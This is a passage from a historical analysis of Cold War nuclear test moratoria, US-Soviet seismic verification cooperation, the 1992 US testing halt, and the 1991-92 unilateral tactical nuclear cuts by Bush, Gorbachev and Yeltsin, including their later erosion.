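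Some documents could settle these questions. The Soviet weapons ministry's test schedules for 1985 and 1986 would show how many explosions Gorbachev cancelled, and whether designers had hurried any of them into July. Politburo records from that summer would help explain his motives. Bidgood and Revill note that the archival material on these is slim. The most useful American document would be a classified estimate by the CIA or the weapons laboratories of how much the halt was setting back Soviet designers, especially one from late 1986. If analysts told the White House that the setback was growing and officials went on calling the halt propaganda, then those officials were discounting a signal they had good reason to notice. If nobody made such an estimate, the effects of a more damaging halt might have gone unmeasured too. Reagan wrote in NSDD 203 that he had chosen "the first alternative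 approach" in a paper from his arms control advisers. The alternatives he rejected would show how far any of the advisers had been willing to go to meet Gorbachev.

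## What the unanswered test moratorium changed later

Reagan refused to join the Soviet moratorium, but American scientists offered to check that Soviet testing had stopped, and the House of Representatives voted to make the United States stop too. Experts from the two governments began meeting to discuss how to measure explosions. In October 1992, less than six years after Soviet testing resumed, a new law halted American tests. Participants have written much of this history, and they tend to trace the later successes back to the moratorium and their own work on it. The dates and vote counts support some of these claims better than others.

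### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1985 American officials suggested that the Soviet Union might be breaking its own moratorium with small tests in Kazakhstan. They had less reason to suspect tests at the other Soviet site, on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, because seismometers in nearby Norway covered it. That October Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, met the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen and suggested that a credible third party might come and check. Von Hippel then looked for one, as he and Kurokawa recount in *Citizen Scientist* (2019).

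Three candidates to monitor the Soviet test halt travelled to Moscow in May 1986. An international group of parliamentarians could not monitor a halt that the United States had not joined, and the Reagan administration would not let the US Geological Survey take part. That left the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group whose physicist Thomas Cochran had drawn up a plan. On 28 May the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. A team from three American universities set up the first one in Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (Berger, Brune and colleagues, 1987).

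Velikhov gave differing accounts of who allowed the visit. He told von Hippel that hardliners in the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, had strongly opposed it, and that Gorbachev then suggested dropping it. Velikhov said he replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." But in Russian Peace and Democracy's *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute* (1997), he said he already had permission after talking to Gorbachev and the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev.

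The party's paperwork fits the second version a little better. In *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), the Central Committee approved the stations on 9 July, the day the first one was set up, and accepted a memorandum that the defence minister and five other senior figures had written two weeks earlier. The Politburo may still have argued about it. The Central Committee also told the party's propaganda department to publicise the project with an interview in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations, so Gorbachev's government was again taking a real risk and publicising it widely.

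The first instruments stood on the surface and recorded earthquakes and background noise, since nobody was testing. The permanent ones were to go into boreholes about 100 metres deep. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) predicted that they would detect explosions at the site as small as a few tons of TNT, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb.

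Test ban opponents had proposed several ways Moscow could hide a test, such as setting off the bomb while the ground was still shaking from an earthquake. In July 1986, von Hippel showed Gorbachev why this would probably fail. A Norwegian seismic array had recorded an earthquake in September 1979. Only the earthquake was visible at the frequencies seismologists normally used, but at slightly higher frequencies its signal faded and a sharp spike appeared from a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan.

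A test inside a large underground cavern is harder to rule out because the cavern muffles the shock. Opponents of a ban claimed that this could weaken the signal by a factor of 300. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban*, a paper given to a scientific colloquium in October 1988, put the factor at about 70 at low frequencies, based on an experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity, and about 7 at high frequencies. A muffled 5-kiloton test would therefore look like an unmuffled explosion of about 70 tons at low frequencies but about 700 tons at high ones, so high-frequency instruments would have a much better chance of detecting it.

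However, three stations around one test site could not monitor every salt deposit in the Soviet Union. *Verifying a Nuclear Test Ban* (1988) quotes a finding by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, that instruments outside the country could reliably monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Most experts thought that a network inside the country, backed by strict treaty rules, could lower this threshold to about 5 kilotons.

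The project therefore did more to show that Moscow would accept foreign instruments than to prove that they could detect every test. That was a change from 1962, when Kennedy and Khrushchev failed to ban underground tests partly because they could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. The moratorium fairly clearly contributed to this change, because Velikhov wanted outsiders in Kazakhstan to answer the charge that the Soviet Union was cheating on its halt. But he had been interested in verification since 1983 or 1984, so he might have tried something similar later even without the moratorium.

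### Four votes in the House

Before the seismologists reached Kazakhstan, many members of Congress already wanted a test ban. In February 1986 the House urged Reagan to resume talks on a complete ban, the Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported, but the resolution did not bind him. On 8 August the House amended the annual defence bill to bar American tests above one kiloton for a year. The bar would apply only if the Soviet Union also refrained and accepted better verification, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 99th Congress > House > Vote 726*. This was the first binding halt to testing that the House had passed.

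| Date | Measure | For–against | Share in favour | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1986 | Non-binding call for talks | 268–148 | 64% | Halted |
| August 1986 | One-year limit of one kiloton | 234–155 | 60% | Halted |
| May 1987 | Limit of one kiloton | 234–187 | 56% | Resumed |
| April 1988 | Limit of one kiloton | 214–186 | 54% | Resumed |

The NRDC credited the August vote to its project. It reported that moderates, including the amendment's sponsor, Les Aspin, had seen the stations as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. The timing fits this account, since the vote came a month after the first station opened. Test ban supporters in Congress also had copies of the first recordings. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), written by three scientists who took part in the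 events, likewise describes a "dramatic impact" on the House.

But 268 members had already voted for test ban talks in February. At most, the project helped persuade some of them to go from urging a ban to imposing a limit, and the vote totals don't show how many. The Soviet halt probably mattered more than the seismometers, because members could offer a halt that would last as long as Moscow's, and Moscow had by then gone a year without a test.

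In May 1987, three months after Soviet testing resumed, the limit again won exactly 234 votes in the House (*House Backs Ban on Anti-Satellite Tests*, Los Angeles Times). Support there therefore did not depend on the Soviet halt continuing. The moratorium may have persuaded members who kept that view after it ended, or most of them may have favoured a ban all along.

None of these votes stopped a test. In a statement on 14 August 1986, the White House said "we have repeatedly rejected" the one-year ban (Reagan Library, 1986). House negotiators gave it up in October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev at Reykjavik. In return, Reagan promised to send the two unratified testing treaties of the 1970s to the Senate early the next year, according to The Press' *Reagan's military budget cut* (1986). The vote had therefore won House members a concession, though much less than a halt to testing. The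 Senate later defeated a similar proposal.

### What the officials agreed

In July 1986, American and Soviet government experts met in Geneva for the first of six rounds of talks on testing. Much of the argument was about how to tell whether a test had gone over the 150-kiloton limit. The second of the older treaties applied that limit to explosions for civil purposes, such as excavation, so that neither side could disguise a weapons test as one.

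Seismologists estimate the size, or yield, of an explosion from the shaking it causes far away:

magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + site correction

A and B come from past explosions of known yield. The correction accounts for differences in rock between test sites. Hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the shock, while the cooler rock under Kazakhstan lets more of it through, so the same bomb looks bigger in Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives an example from Alaska, where an American test of 80 kilotons looked like 300 when analysts applied the Nevada formula. If the correction was too small, a legal Soviet test would look like a violation, and the Reagan administration had accused Moscow of several likely violations. Van der Vink and Paine found that, with the best estimate of the correction, the Soviet tests fell within the scatter expected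 if Moscow was keeping to the limit.

The two governments agreed on 17 September 1987 to open formal negotiations. They would settle verification of the two old treaties first, then discuss tighter limits, with an end to testing as the ultimate goal. They tried out the measurements in the Joint Verification Experiment, setting off one nuclear explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Each side measured both explosions with its own instruments placed near the bomb. The Senate unanimously consented to the treaties in September 1990, and they took effect that December.

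Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject of test limits and prepared the way for these results. Amramina and Pilipenko, in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the seismic project, argue that the scientists got the deadlocked talks moving. The scientists can hardly have persuaded the governments to start talks, because the official meetings began in the same month as the monitoring. They may have helped later, since they used chemical explosions to measure how well the rock near the test sites carried shock waves, which directly affects the site correction.

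Reagan, however, had proposed visits to test sites in 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, and the talks took up issues in the order the Americans wanted. The experiment required two nuclear explosions, so Moscow could not have taken part while its moratorium lasted. The treaties also changed little. Both governments already said they were keeping to the 150-kiloton limit, and together they had carried out about 500 tests under it before ratification. President Bush's administration told the Senate it would need a period of experience with the treaties before it considered any further restriction, but did not say how long that period would be.

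Even so, the agreement took away one of the administration's arguments. Van der Vink and Paine believe that opponents of a ban had exaggerated the problems of verification because they wanted to keep developing new warheads. Once the Soviet Union had let Americans measure a bomb in Kazakhstan, those opponents had to rely more on defending testing itself. This plausibly contributed to what Congress did in 1992, but the effect is hard to measure. Paine was also a participant, having attended the 1986 workshop in Moscow as a congressional aide, and later worked for the NRDC.

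### The second Soviet halt and the law of 1992

In February 1989 an underground test at the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan leaked radioactive gas. A protest movement called for the site to be closed, and one of its leaders won a seat in the new Soviet parliament. The last test at the site took place that October. Moscow moved its programme to Novaya Zemlya. Yeltsin and others opposed testing there, and Moscow carried out a single test, on 24 October 1990. Kazakhstan's government closed its site for good in August 1991.

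When Gorbachev announced a second halt on 5 October 1991, as part of his answer to Bush's weapons cuts, the Soviet Union had not tested for almost a year and had lost its main test site, so he was giving up far less than in 1985. He was still giving up something, because in February 1992 Yeltsin quietly ordered preparations for two to four tests in case the moratorium ended. But if the American response had depended on how much the Soviets gave up, the first halt should have achieved more than the second.

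The second moratorium led to a law. Yeltsin kept the halt in force and called on the United States to match it, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) describes how members of both parties responded to Moscow with a bill for a one-year American halt. Bush tried to stop the bill in July by limiting American tests to six a year, for safety and reliability only. Congress passed a modified version anyway, as an amendment to an energy spending bill. Its sponsors were Mark Hatfield, a Republican who had visited Hiroshima as a naval officer a month after the bombing, James Exon, a moderate Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, and George Mitchell, the Democratic leader in the Senate. Bush signed it very reluctantly a month before the presidential election.

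The law stopped American tests for nine months. It then allowed up to 15 more tests under strict conditions, and banned testing after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Like the House amendment of 1986, it made American restraint depend on what other countries did.

The weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests in the spring of 1993. Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, surprised her staff by calling a meeting of experts, including von Hippel, before deciding. He and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons designer, doubted that the tests met the law's conditions. A safety test had to involve a specific new safety feature, and the only one available was a less sensitive explosive for submarine missile warheads, which the Navy had refused. As von Hippel remembers it, one laboratory director then said in effect that the laboratories could accept a halt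 if their funding stayed the same.

O'Leary concluded that the tests were unnecessary. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed, but Clinton sided with her. In July he announced that testing would undercut American efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and lead other countries to resume testing. The laboratories received money for computer simulations and for experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. By 2019 the Energy Department's spending on weapons was well above Cold War levels, even though the number of operational warheads had fallen by about 80% since the Cold War ended.

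Clinton had warned that he would prepare to test again if another country broke the moratorium. China tested in October 1993, but he did not resume testing. China and France finished their last test series in 1996, and that September the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The end of the Cold War could also explain why the United States stopped testing. By October 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed, Bush had cancelled several nuclear weapons programmes, and Americans wanted to spend less on defence. Protesters in Kazakhstan had done much to stop Soviet testing, regardless of what Gorbachev wanted. On this view, Congress would have ended American testing in the early 1990s even if Gorbachev had never announced a moratorium in 1985.

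A majority of the House voted to restrict nuclear testing in August 1986, before the Reykjavik summit and more than a year before the superpowers signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Its share of the vote then shrank as relations improved, which is the best evidence against a simple link between better relations and support for test limits. The idea of restricting tests also predated Gorbachev. American presidents had sought a complete ban since the 1950s, and in June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Von Hippel suspects that this movement influenced Gorbachev by showing him that Americans might listen to his offers.

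The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives another reason not to treat the end of the Cold War as a separate cause. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), he argues that scientists and doctors working across borders helped change Soviet security policy, and so contributed to ending the Cold War. Their influence depended on how each government worked. Few outsiders could reach a Soviet leader, but he could act on an idea quickly once he accepted it. Americans could easily reach a member of Congress, who then had to win over both chambers and a president. The testing record fits this well. American seismologists were at work in Kazakhstan six weeks after signing their agreement, while the House majority of 1986 waited six years for a law.

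Evangelista's argument is stronger on Soviet decisions than on American ones. The collapse of the Soviet Union still best explains why the Senate accepted in 1992 what it had earlier refused. The House had been willing for years, and the technical case for a ban had existed since at least 1988. The first moratorium probably had more influence on the law's form than on its passage, because it had given Congress several years' practice in writing halts that depended on the other side's restraint. It also brought in people such as Paine and von Hippel, who were still working on the issue in 1993. Without the moratorium, Congress might have settled for Bush's limit of six tests a year.

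The best way to check this would be through the private papers of senators who opposed a halt in the 1980s and supported one in 1992, or interviews with them. The first moratorium deserves more credit if they cited Soviet openness about verification than if they mainly thought the Soviet threat had gone.

### The moratoria since October 2025

The test ban treaty has never taken effect because nine of the 44 named countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position. The 1992 law no longer bars American tests either, because it allowed them to resume if another country tested after September 1996, and India did so in 1998. Since then, both the American and the Russian halts have depended on each government's own policy.

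In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered American testing to start "because of other countries’ testing programs" (quoted in Schneider 2025, *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*). A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on whether Russia should prepare to test. At the end of July 2026 neither country had openly resumed testing. Von Hippel and colleagues wrote then that every nuclear-armed state except North Korea had complied with the test ban treaty since 1998.

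Schneider, a former Pentagon official, disputes this. He cites a 2020 State Department report that concluded Russia had carried out experiments that released some nuclear energy. The United States follows a "zero-yield" standard, which rules out any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, and Schneider argues that Russia gains knowledge that America gives up. But the State Department also said it did not know how many self-sustaining reactions Russia had produced in 2019, "if any". Von Hippel and colleagues reply that Washington has published no evidence of Russian tests, and that its seismic evidence about China is ambiguous.

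The stations planned for Kazakhstan in 1986 could not have resolved this dispute. They were meant to detect explosions of a few tons at a known site, while the suspected Russian experiments may take place inside sealed containers and release far less energy. Von Hippel cites a National Academy of Sciences review that concluded that the benefits of a ban in limiting new weapons far outweigh anything a country could learn from very small secret tests. An American president who accepted that finding could keep the moratorium even if Russia was secretly conducting such tests.

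## The 1991 nuclear cuts: why Moscow followed and what lasted

Gorbachev kept up his test moratorium for nineteen months without persuading the United States to join. In 1991 the United States moved first, when President Bush announced a long list of nuclear cuts on 27 September. Gorbachev responded within eight days. The exchange dealt mainly with tactical weapons, which no treaty limited then or limits now. Neither government gained the right to inspect what the other did with its warheads.

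### Two lists, eight days apart

*The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2018) gives most of the American numbers in the table. Koch, a former arms control official, interviewed people involved in the American decision. START was the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that Bush and Gorbachev had signed in July.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all, about 2,100 | Destroy all, and all nuclear mines |
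| Air-defence warheads | No step | Move to central storage, destroy some |
| Naval tactical weapons | Take off ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many (in the end about half) | Take off the same types of vessel and aircraft; destroy some |
| Long-range bombers | All off alert | All off alert |
| Long-range land missiles | Take Minuteman II missiles due for scrapping off alert | Take 503 off alert, 134 of them with several warheads each |
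| Missile submarines | No step | Retire three more, with 48 launchers |
| Cancelled programmes | Two mobile long-range missiles; a short-range missile for bombers and its tactical version | A small mobile long-range missile; a short-range missile for bombers; upgrades to rail-based missiles |
| Long-range warheads | No step | 5,000 instead of the 6,000 START allowed |
| Nuclear tests | No step | Halt for a year |
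| Troops | No step | 700,000 fewer |

Bush's list did not reduce the nuclear bombs that American aircraft could drop in Europe, but NATO ministers announced a large cut in mid-October, reportedly from about 1,400 to 700. Gorbachev offered to go further by scrapping all naval tactical nuclear weapons and putting all those for tactical aircraft into storage, if Washington did the same. Storing the aircraft weapons would have removed all American nuclear bombs from Europe. Washington refused, as Koch thinks Moscow probably expected.

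Gorbachev's list is longer, but its strategic items involved little sacrifice. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991) judged that Moscow had quickly accepted several steps with "minimal impact" on its strategic forces. Of the 503 missiles, 326 were old single-warhead SS-11s, and Soviet officials said 126 of those had already come off alert. Another declassified assessment, The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative* (1991), also found that the total included missiles the Soviet Union had already deactivated. Koch adds that Soviet bombers did not routinely stand on alert, and that START would have required removing the submarines anyway.

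Bush had also asked Moscow to give up all its land-based missiles that carried more than one warhead. This would have been a sacrifice because those missiles carried most of the Soviet long-range warheads, while the United States kept most of its own on submarines. The American delegation in Moscow reported that the response was "a uniform strong negative".

The tactical pledges went much deeper. CIA analysts estimated in *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) that the pledges covered almost 75% of Moscow's tactical warheads, but they doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out and expected him to ask for American help. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) reports that experts have called the exchange "the most spontaneous and dramatic reversal" of the nuclear arms race, which seems a fair description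 for tactical weapons.

A second round followed in January 1992. Bush ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and the newest submarine warhead, cancelled the rest of the small land-based missile programme and capped the B-2 stealth bomber at 20 aircraft. Yeltsin replied the next day. He repeated Gorbachev's promise to destroy all nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, and gave fractions where Gorbachev had said "some". Russia would destroy a third of its naval tactical warheads, half of its air-defence warheads and half of its tactical air weapons. Bush had also proposed a treaty to get rid of land-based missiles with several warheads. The two presidents signed one, START II, a year later, but it never took effect.

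### A few hours' warning

On the morning of 27 September, James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev on the plan and apparently left him a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev to discuss it and ask for his reaction. Koch describes Gorbachev as somewhat cautious but positive. Gorbachev also agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response.

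Bush also called the leaders of Britain, France and Germany, and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, called the head of NATO. Bush called Yeltsin too, though according to Bidgood and Revill he had never before discussed an arms control initiative with him. The call made sense because Yeltsin by then had at least as much say as Gorbachev over what would happen to weapons in Russia. Bush and Scowcroft were telling these leaders what Bush was about to do, and left them no time to ask for significant changes.

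Gorbachev used much the same method on 5 October. He telephoned Bush, sent him the main points in writing and went on television an hour later, though he did not brief Yeltsin. An American team had landed in Moscow at midday to argue for a positive reply. The Foreign Ministry gave the team's leader a copy of the speech before the team could make its case.

Gorbachev got less warning than Reagan had in 1985 and did not complain, so the length of the warning can't explain why Moscow responded better to this offer than Washington had to the moratorium. The telephone call may have helped by letting Gorbachev approve what Bush would say about him. Bidgood and Revill think that the personal approach, the good relations between the two men and the size of the cuts all probably contributed, and that the evidence doesn't show how much each one mattered. Judging by the 1985 record, the call mattered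 least of the three.

### What Washington gave up

Bush destroyed weapons that had already lost most of their purpose. The Lance missile had a range of about 130 kilometres and nuclear artillery had a much shorter one, so from western Germany they could mostly hit targets in eastern Germany, which had been part of the same NATO country since October 1990. In May 1990 Bush had cancelled the replacement for Lance and new nuclear artillery warheads for Europe. That July, NATO's leaders had called for removing nuclear artillery from Europe, though only under an agreement with Moscow.

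The US armed forces put up little resistance. Senior officers had discussed such cuts for some time, and the war against Iraq had just shown how much they could do with accurate conventional weapons. The Navy was interested in taking nuclear Tomahawk cruise missiles off its surface ships. Nuclear weapons needed guards and storage space, and they caused trouble with countries such as New Zealand, which turned away ships that might be carrying them. Sokov and Potter report in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that the Joint Chiefs of Staff first drew up a package that would have eliminated all the Navy's tactical nuclear weapons.

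Resistance to the initiative came from civilians in the office of Dick Cheney, the defence secretary. They thought tactical weapons based abroad and at sea were essential for protecting allies and for reassuring them that the United States would do so. They insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage, and Bush agreed, but they could not stop the initiative. Koch wrote in an earlier study, quoted by Bidgood and Revill, that saying no "was not an option" once the president had made his wishes plain.

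Congress was already moving to end the cancelled programmes. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against paying for the mobile Peacekeeper, the mobile version of the small missile and the new short-range missile for bombers. Scowcroft told NATO's secretary general that the tactical version of that short-range missile was "a terrible program".

Bush wanted to save money too. The federal deficit was about $200 billion a year and growing, and he had asked his advisers whether any step could both cut military spending and signal that the world had changed. But the September measures probably saved little at first, because the warheads already existed and dismantling them was expensive. Bush warned in his television address that some steps might cost money in the near term. The January round saved more because it cut back the Air Force's plan to buy 75 B-2s. Bush put the savings from that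 month's defence cuts at $50 billion over five years, but this included cuts to conventional forces.

The 1991 cuts give plenty of support to critics who say that states give up only what they can spare. The main thing of value that Bush gave up was bargaining power. NATO had meant to trade its nuclear artillery for Soviet cuts, and the Soviet Union had perhaps 22,000 tactical nuclear weapons by the estimate Sokov and Potter cite, far more than the United States. By acting alone, Bush lost the chance to demand inspections or a count of Soviet weapons in return. But START had taken about nine years to negotiate, and in September 1991 nobody could be sure that the Soviet Union would last long enough to conclude another treaty.

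The cuts were also a weak signal of American intentions. Tactical nuclear weapons are most useful to the side with weaker conventional forces, which by 1991 was no longer NATO. An American government that hoped to exploit Soviet weakness could have made the same offer, because it would have benefited from removing these weapons from Europe. By Kydd's reasoning about reassurance, Soviet officials should have learned little from an offer that either a friendly or a hostile America would have made. Some of them thought so too, but Gorbachev still accepted the offer.

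### Why Moscow followed

In August 1991 hardliners had held Gorbachev in Crimea for three days while they tried to take over the government. The coup failed, but for a time nobody in Washington knew who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union was also breaking up, with nuclear weapons spread across its territory. There were 3,429 strategic warheads in republics other than Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016). Tactical warheads caused even more worry because they were smaller, easier to move and kept in many more places.

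Sokov and Potter believe the same fear drove the Soviet reply. Nikolai Sokov was working in the Soviet foreign ministry at the time. The two men report that the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement with an armed wing, tried to seize nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. The Soviet military foiled the attempt. By the time Bush spoke, it had begun to bring tactical warheads back from most of the republics but had not finished.

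Koch explains how a deal with Washington could help Moscow get warheads out of the other Soviet republics. A republic such as Ukraine might refuse to hand them over if they would simply enlarge Russia's arsenal, but it would be more willing if Russia promised to destroy them alongside American ones. Gorbachev could not have made that promise without Bush's offer.

Bidgood and Revill are more cautious, and say it is unclear whether worries about control shaped the Soviet reply. The list of weapons Gorbachev promised to destroy is inconclusive. It included all the artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, which the army had scattered widely, but Bush had asked him for exactly that. Bush had also asked him to destroy all the air-defence warheads, and he promised to destroy only some. If he had been concerned only about theft, he might have agreed to destroy them all, although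 moving the warheads into safer storage would have reduced the danger.

Many senior Soviet political and military officials doubted that the American offer was genuine. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, recorded in his diary that they had to be convinced. The promise of savings may have persuaded some of them. Bidgood and Revill cite an estimate by Vitaly Kataev, a defence industry official, that the Soviet measures would save 11,033 million roubles, about 11% of the official 1991 defence budget.

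Kataev's figures, in a translation from the National Security Archive (1991), give little support to the idea that Moscow scrapped its tactical warheads to save money. He expected the whole package to save 12,150 million roubles and cost 1,117 million. Destroying the tactical weapons, and no longer making or maintaining them, would save 1,758 million and cost 960 million, leaving 798 million, or about 7% of the package's net saving. The largest saving, 4,700 million, apparently came from cutting 700,000 troops, which Gorbachev could have done independently of Bush.

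Kataev also drew up the estimate on 16 October, eleven days after Gorbachev's speech, so it cannot have influenced the decision, though earlier versions may have circulated. The savings are also hard to express reliably in dollars, because the result depends heavily on the exchange rate. Bidgood and Revill give about $263 million, using a rate of 42 roubles to the dollar. At the rate the Soviet state used for foreign trade, under two roubles to the dollar, the same savings would come to more than $6 billion.

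The military did protect its nuclear bombers. According to Chernyaev, the leadership seriously considered eliminating all of them, which would have saved far more. The defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, an air force officer, rejected the idea.

Gorbachev had personal reasons to answer quickly as well. The CIA thought the speed and scope of his reply were meant mainly to show the Americans that he was still in charge after the coup. He was also competing with Yeltsin, whose advisers had prepared a plan to cut strategic forces by two-thirds after START, while Gorbachev proposed cutting them by half.

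Relations between the governments were also much better than in 1985. Moscow had joined Washington in condemning Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, the two had just signed START, and Bush had known Gorbachev since 1985. Both countries had largely finished their latest round of weapons development, so neither could use the cuts to halt the other's program partway through, which had been one of the main American suspicions about the test moratorium.

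The threshold of belief for joining in, L / (G + L), was also far lower for Moscow than it had been for Washington in 1985. Moscow had much to gain (G) because it already wanted many of its tactical warheads back from the republics, and little to lose (L) if Bush secretly kept some of his. If L was a tenth of G, for example, a belief of just over 9% that the Americans would keep their word was enough, so an official who thought they were probably lying could still see the sense in bringing the warheads home.

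### Taking a risk to avoid a loss

Matthew Fuhrmann and Bryan Early offer a different explanation in *Following START* (2008), based on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people who expect to lose something will take risks they would otherwise avoid. In one of the original experiments, participants imagined choosing between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000. Although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average, 80% chose the certain money. When the same amounts were losses, 92% chose the gamble, although it would cost them more on average.

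Fuhrmann and Early argue that this is why leaders in 1991 accepted the risks of cutting without a treaty or inspections. The coup had made the existing situation look like a losing one. If leaders waited for negotiations, a breakaway republic or an armed group might gain control of warheads, so a quick cut seemed worth the risk that the other side would cheat.

The theory fits the timing well. American officers had been discussing tactical cuts for some time, and the Berlin Wall had been down for nearly two years, yet Bush acted only after the coup. NATO had wanted an agreement before it gave up its nuclear artillery, and he dropped this condition within weeks of the coup. If he had been responding only to the end of the Cold War, he could have taken longer.

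It is less convincing on whether Bush was taking much of a risk. He kept thousands of long-range warheads, his Joint Chiefs were content to give up even more tactical warheads than he did, and he planned to go ahead even if Moscow did nothing. Leaving the Soviet warheads where they were may have been the more dangerous choice for him. If so, ordinary caution, rather than an unusual appetite for risk, explains what he did.

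Prospect theory's predictions also depend on what a leader compares the present with. Bush was doing better in almost every respect than in 1985, but he was facing a loss if the comparison was with a Soviet Union that kept its weapons secure. A scholar who chooses the comparison after seeing the decision can make the theory fit either way. Notes of the White House discussions in September 1991 would be a better guide, if they show whether Bush's advisers thought of the cuts as a gamble or as an overdue clear-out.

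Gorbachev is perhaps the better example. In 1991, as the Soviet Union and its economy collapsed and he lost his hold on power, he accepted an offer that many of his officials distrusted. But he had also halted nuclear tests in 1985, when he was new to power and not facing this collapse, so his willingness may have come partly from his character.

The fear of losing control of warheads best explains the timing of the cuts, and the low value of the weapons explains why neither military blocked them. Trust probably explains the speed of the Soviet reply more than its content. The fear gave both governments the same interest. Bush worried about Soviet warheads at least as much as Gorbachev did, so he had a stronger reason than rivals usually have to want the other side to keep control of its arsenal.

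### What lasted without inspectors

The reductions were very large by any estimate. The American stockpile of all nuclear warheads fell from 21,392 in December 1990 to 10,979 four years later. By May 1992 the last Soviet tactical warheads had left the other republics for Russia, and that July Bush announced that the United States had finished withdrawing its tactical weapons from ships and overseas bases, except for the bombs in Europe. NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, says the initiatives took perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons out of service. Sokov and Potter put the number at 25,000 or more. Neither country had published a starting figure, so outsiders cannot check which estimate is closer.

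Destroying the warheads took longer than either side had planned. In Madrid on 29 October 1991, Gorbachev gave Bush a paper that set a deadline for each type. Chernyaev (1991) preserved the paper, *Gorbachev's report on the Soviet steps*, with his diary. The Soviet Union would finish with naval weapons in 1995, air-defence warheads in 1996, mines in 1998, and artillery shells and short-range missile warheads in 2000. Russia missed the last of these dates and probably finished in 2006 or 2007. But the United States also finished late, in 2003 instead of 1998, mainly because it lacked money and dismantling capacity, so Russia's lateness is weak evidence of cheating.

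Information sharing was a bigger disappointment. The two governments agreed in October 1991 to report to each other on their progress, but Koch says the Russian reports became less and less informative until the exchange stopped. Russia and NATO began sharing percentages through a joint council in 1997, but stopped with the war in Kosovo in 1999.

In 2004 Russian diplomats said Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75% and had almost completed its pledges. Six months later the Foreign Ministry called the pledges a gesture of goodwill and denied that Russia was bound by them. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who was in charge of storing Russia's warheads, said the 75% cut went beyond the 64% that Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised. These percentages can't be used to work out how many weapons are left without knowing the starting number. The difference between 64% and 75% is about 2,400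 warheads if Russia started with 22,000, and 1,650 if it started with 15,000.

The two sides had not agreed on what "central storage" meant. American officials took it to mean sites well away from the ships, aircraft and missiles that would carry the warheads. Russia took it to mean any site run by the defence ministry's nuclear custodians, including those at naval bases. A warhead could therefore be moved from a submarine to a nearby bunker and still count as withdrawn. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia could put tactical weapons back on its ships if necessary. The United States had kept the same option, because Bush had promised only that its ships would not carry them "under normal circumstances".

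In February 2018 the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review accused Russia of violating the initiatives. The Russian Foreign Ministry replied that they "remain fully relevant for us today". The accusation gave Russia an obvious reason to say that it still honoured its promise, though Sokov and Potter found the reaffirmation unexpected and without apparent reason. They also saw no reason at the time to believe that Russia had deployed nuclear warheads for its Iskander short-range missile, which could carry them.

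That became harder to maintain in 2023, when Russia announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus and trained Belarusian crews to use nuclear-capable Iskanders. Gorbachev and Yeltsin had both promised to destroy all warheads of this kind. If Russia has since built new ones, it has defeated what most people would take to be the purpose of that promise, even though it kept its word to scrap the old ones. The move also returned tactical weapons to one of the republics from which Moscow had hurried to remove them in 1992.

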